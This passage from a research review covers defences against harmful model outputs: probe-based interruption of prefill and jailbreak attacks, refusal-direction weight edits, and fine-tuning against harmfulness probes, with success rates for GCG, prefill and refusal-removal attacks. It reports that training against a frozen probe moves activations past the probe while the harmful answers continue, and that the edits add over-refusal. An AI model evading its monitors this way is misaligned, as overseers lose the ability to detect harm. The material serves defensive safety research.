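The nearly perfect result on prefills may partly reflect how the data was made. A GPT model that the researchers had fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests wrote both the harmful answers used to train the probe and the prefills used to test it. The harmless training answers came from other collections, so the probe could have learned to recognise that model's style, as earlier probes learned the style of particular request datasets. The tests with jailbreaks are more convincing because the target models wrote their own answers. Four kinds of jailbreak succeeded against Gemma more than half the time on average without the probe,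 and about 2% of the time with it.

The version that lets the model continue depends on earlier safety training, because the model itself has to produce the refusal. It worked best on models that already refused reliably, and less well on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which refuses less reliably. Claude Sonnet 4 refused less than a quarter of the time after a harmful prefill of 100 tokens without the defence, but more than 95% of the time with it, even when the prefill was 500 tokens.

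The probe version stopped nearly all the harmful answers from the DeepSeek model too, so it doesn't need a model that already tends strongly to refuse. It may still depend on post-training. Zhang and colleagues think refusal training concentrates information about harm in the tokens that open the assistant's turn, and a base model normally hasn't been trained on those tokens. They found that inserting a newline instead gave a weaker signal. A probe on a base model could use a plain label such as "Assistant:", but they didn't test whether that would work as well.

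### Strengthening refusal in the weights

Both of these systems need a program to monitor the model as it runs. Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025), in *Turning the Spell Around*, made a permanent change to the weights instead. They used 50 pairs of harmful and harmless instructions to compute a difference-of-means direction, then edited every matrix W that writes to the residual stream:

W′ = W + α · ŝ w̄ᵀ

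Here ŝ is the direction scaled to length 1, w̄ is the average of the rows of W, and α sets the strength of the edit. For an input u, the new output is:

W′u = Wu + α (w̄ · u) ŝ

The edited matrix outputs Wu plus α(w̄ · u) times the refusal direction. Because w̄ is the average row, w̄ · u is the average of the numbers in Wu. If that average is 0.02 and α is 5, the edit adds 0.1 times the refusal direction. If the average is −0.02, the edit subtracts the same amount, which pushes the model away from refusal. The formula therefore doesn't guarantee more refusals for every request, and the case for the method rests mainly on its measured effects.

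The table shows results before and after the edit for five of the nine instruct models that Abu Shairah and colleagues tested. The harmless requests came from Alpaca, and the last column gives the success rate of jailbreaks from the WildJailbreak dataset.

| Model | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests answered | Successful jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 90.4% → 99.3% | 98.6% → 91.4% | 91.8% → 58.8% |
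| Llama-3.2-1B | 79.5% → 92.7% | 99.2% → 95.9% | 18.7% → 7.5% |
| Yi-6B | 81.3% → 99.5% | 99.6% → 97.7% | 89.4% → 44.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95.8% → 100% | 100% → 99.0% | 90.7% → 36.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98.2% → 99.1% | 99.6% → 99.6% | 14.8% → 1.8% |

The edit greatly reduced successful jailbreaks, although more than a third still worked on some models. It had little effect on general knowledge. Scores on MMLU, a broad test of academic subjects, changed by at most 0.6 percentage points. The largest loss on any of the six ability tests was 4.4 points.

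The smallest Qwen model stopped answering about 7% of ordinary requests from Alpaca. These requests seldom sound dangerous, so the figure probably understates over-refusal. The edit does not test for harm. It pushes every request closer to refusal and relies on the model to respond differently to harmful and harmless ones, so it is most likely to affect borderline requests, such as those in XSTest.

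Abu Shairah and colleagues also report that the method restored refusals in Dolphin models, which their developers had fine-tuned to ignore safety. However, these models had been through post-training. The closest evidence for a base model comes from the steering experiments in which adding a refusal direction made models refuse both harmful and harmless requests.

*HARC* links refusal more closely to the recognition of harm by fine-tuning a model to couple its harmfulness and refusal directions at positions in both the request and the answer. This should make the model refuse more selectively than a general push towards refusal would, but it requires further training.

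### Using a probe as the training signal

A probe can also guide fine-tuning without any examples of refusals. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) tests this on two instruct models that comply with many harmful requests. One is Llama 3 8B Instruct with its refusal direction removed, and the other is Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1, which its developers had not trained to refuse. The paper calls them "base models", but neither is a base model in the usual sense.

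The researchers first trained a probe on the activations from 750 harmful and 750 harmless answers in BeaverTails. They then repeated the following steps 50 times:

1. The model answers eight harmful and eight harmless requests.
2. The probe scores every token of these answers, and the training procedure penalises high scores.
3. The procedure makes a small change to the model's weights to reduce the penalty.
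4. The researchers either leave the probe as it was or update it on the changed model's activations for the original BeaverTails answers.

If z is the probe's score for a token, with positive scores meaning harmful, the penalty for that token is:

penalty = max(0, 1 + z)

A score of 2 gives a penalty of 3, a score of −0.4 gives 0.6, and any score of −1 or lower gives none. The procedure averages this penalty over all tokens. To help preserve the model's general abilities, it adds a second penalty if the model's predictions on ordinary conversations move away from those of the starting model.

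*Fine-tuning with Harmfulness Probes Leads to Natural Refusals*, from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), describes almost the same experiment and reports matching main findings. It also starts with instruct models whose refusals were removed or never present, uses the same kind of second penalty, and compares frozen probes with probes that the researchers update or retrain from scratch. The designs overlap so much that the two papers shouldn't count as independent confirmation of each other, even if different people wrote them.

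### Why a frozen probe fails

With a frozen probe, the penalty fell to zero, but the models kept giving harmful answers. Training had moved the activations across the probe's boundary without changing the answers much.

Training against a probe can lower the penalty by shifting the activations, without teaching the model to refuse. Suppose tokens in harmful answers have an average score of 2 and tokens in harmless answers an average of −2, with the boundary at 0. If training changes the activations so that every score falls by 4, the averages become −2 and −6. The probe now classifies both kinds of answer as harmless, and the penalty on a typical harmful token drops from 3 to 0. But the two groups are still 4 apart, and the later layers can adapt to the shift and produce much the same text. Ordinary fine-tuning can also shift scores past a fixed threshold, but training against the probe directly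 rewards the shift.

Updating the probe removes the benefit of shifting all the activations. A new boundary halfway between the groups would be at −4, so harmful answers would again score 2 above it and receive the full penalty. To keep the penalty low, the model has to make the activations for its own answers more like those for harmless answers, which it can do by writing less harmful text.

The table shows average StrongREJECT scores for 40 harmful requests. A judge model scores each answer from 0 to 1 by how much harmful help it provides. The GCG attack searches for a string to add to the request, and the prefill attack starts the answer with a promise to help. "Multiple probes" means 16 probes on non-linear features of the activations, any one of which can classify a token as harmful.

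| Model | Plain requests | GCG attack | Prefill attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, refusal removed | 0.76 | 0.34 | 0.72 |
| Trained against a frozen probe | 0.53 | 0.32 | 0.41 |
| Trained against an updated probe | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.14 |
| Trained against updated multiple probes | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| DPO with 750 pairs | 0.52 | 0.03 | 0.73 |
| Original Llama 3 8B Instruct | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.59 |

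The model trained against multiple updated probes scored lower than Meta's original instruct model on all three tests, with by far the largest gap on the prefill attack. Refusal training mainly affects how an answer begins, but the probes penalised harmful tokens throughout the answer, which may explain the difference. DPO gave the best result against GCG but did nothing against prefills. None of these attacks was designed to get around the probes, so the low scores don't show how well the models would resist an attacker who knew how they had been trained.

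New linear probes could also still detect harm after the models were trained against updated probes, with an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.90, compared with 0.88 and 0.89 in the starting models. This may be partly because the penalty applied to answers the model wrote itself, while the updated probes learned from a fixed set of harmful and harmless answers. A model could avoid the penalty by no longer writing harmful text, while still representing harmful and harmless text differently when it read them.

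However, decodability was just as high after training against a frozen probe, so it is not evidence that the training worked. The directions of the updated linear probes also rotated by as much as about 90 degrees during training, so a developer would probably need to retrain a monitor fitted beforehand, even when decodability is high.

### Safer answers without refusals

Training against a probe made the models less harmful but did not teach them to refuse. At the checkpoints the researchers selected, at most 1% of answers to harmful requests were explicit refusals. One trained Llama model answered a request for a bomb-making tutorial with a recipe for chicken fajitas, using "bomb" to mean a delicious dish. Other answers, such as a program with invented functions, looked like compliance but left out everything useful.

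Many answers were broken, especially from Mistral. One request for fake customer reviews produced a list of numbers with nothing beside them. These answers get a low StrongREJECT score because they don't help anyone do harm, but they would be poor behaviour in a product. Someone with a legitimate reason for asking would also not learn that the model had declined, or why.

This happens because training penalises activations associated with harmful answers but gives no example of a good alternative. The damage was mostly limited to harmful requests. The researchers selected checkpoints that kept at least 95% of the starting model's average score on three ability tests, and these refused at most 6% of XSTest's safe prompts. The refusal rate may not reflect every failure, since a model could misinterpret a harmless request without refusing it.

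Training against probes doesn't always produce broken answers. When the researchers used the same method to reduce dishonesty in Qwen3-14B, the share of honest answers under pressure rose from 47% to between 63% and 75%, depending on the probe. The answers stayed coherent and often corrected a false claim in the request. A dishonest answer usually has a clear honest alternative, but the only good answer to a harmful request may be a refusal.

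The lack of explicit refusals did help the models trained against updated probes resist an attack that tries to remove a refusal direction. The attack changed their StrongREJECT scores by only −0.03 to +0.07, but raised the original Llama instruct model's score from 0.09 to 0.76. Models that had learned to avoid harm without refusing probably depended much less on such a direction.

### How long the safety lasts

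Ordinary fine-tuning removed most of the safety that the probes had added. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* fine-tuned the trained Llama models on 400 conversations, then retested them on the 40 harmful requests. The table gives the StrongREJECT scores when all the conversations were harmless and when a fifth were harmful.

| Model | Before | After harmless data | After 20% harmful data |
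|---|---|---|---|
| Trained against updated multiple probes | 0.09 | 0.83 | 0.66 |
| Original Llama 3 8B Instruct | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.86 |

After fine-tuning on only harmless data, the probe-trained model became about as harmful as the model with its refusals removed had been, while the original instruct model hardly changed. The researchers suggest, but didn't test, that the probe training had made only a small update to a model without refusals, and that further fine-tuning overwrote this update. The content of the conversations may also have mattered, because examples of clear, direct answers could teach a model to stop giving evasive or broken ones.

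Making a fifth of the conversations harmful was enough to undo the safety of both models, though the probe-trained one remained somewhat less harmful. Cao and colleagues found that harmless fine-tuning often weakens standard safety training too. The stable score of 0.12 comes from one instruct model and one set of harmless conversations, so other models might lose more safety.

A probe that stays outside the model avoids part of this problem, because fine-tuning can't overwrite it. After Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 2 9B Instruct on Alpaca for 1,000 steps, their probe still stopped more than 99% of harmful answers with a 100-token prefill. Fine-tuning can still weaken a frozen probe that reads a template token, as Cao and colleagues found. The Gemma probe may have kept working because it read a token that followed 100 tokens of harmful text, which made the harm much more obvious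 than the request alone did. Zhang and colleagues also used a learning rate a tenth of the one that undid the probe-trained Llama models, so their fine-tuning may have changed the activations less.
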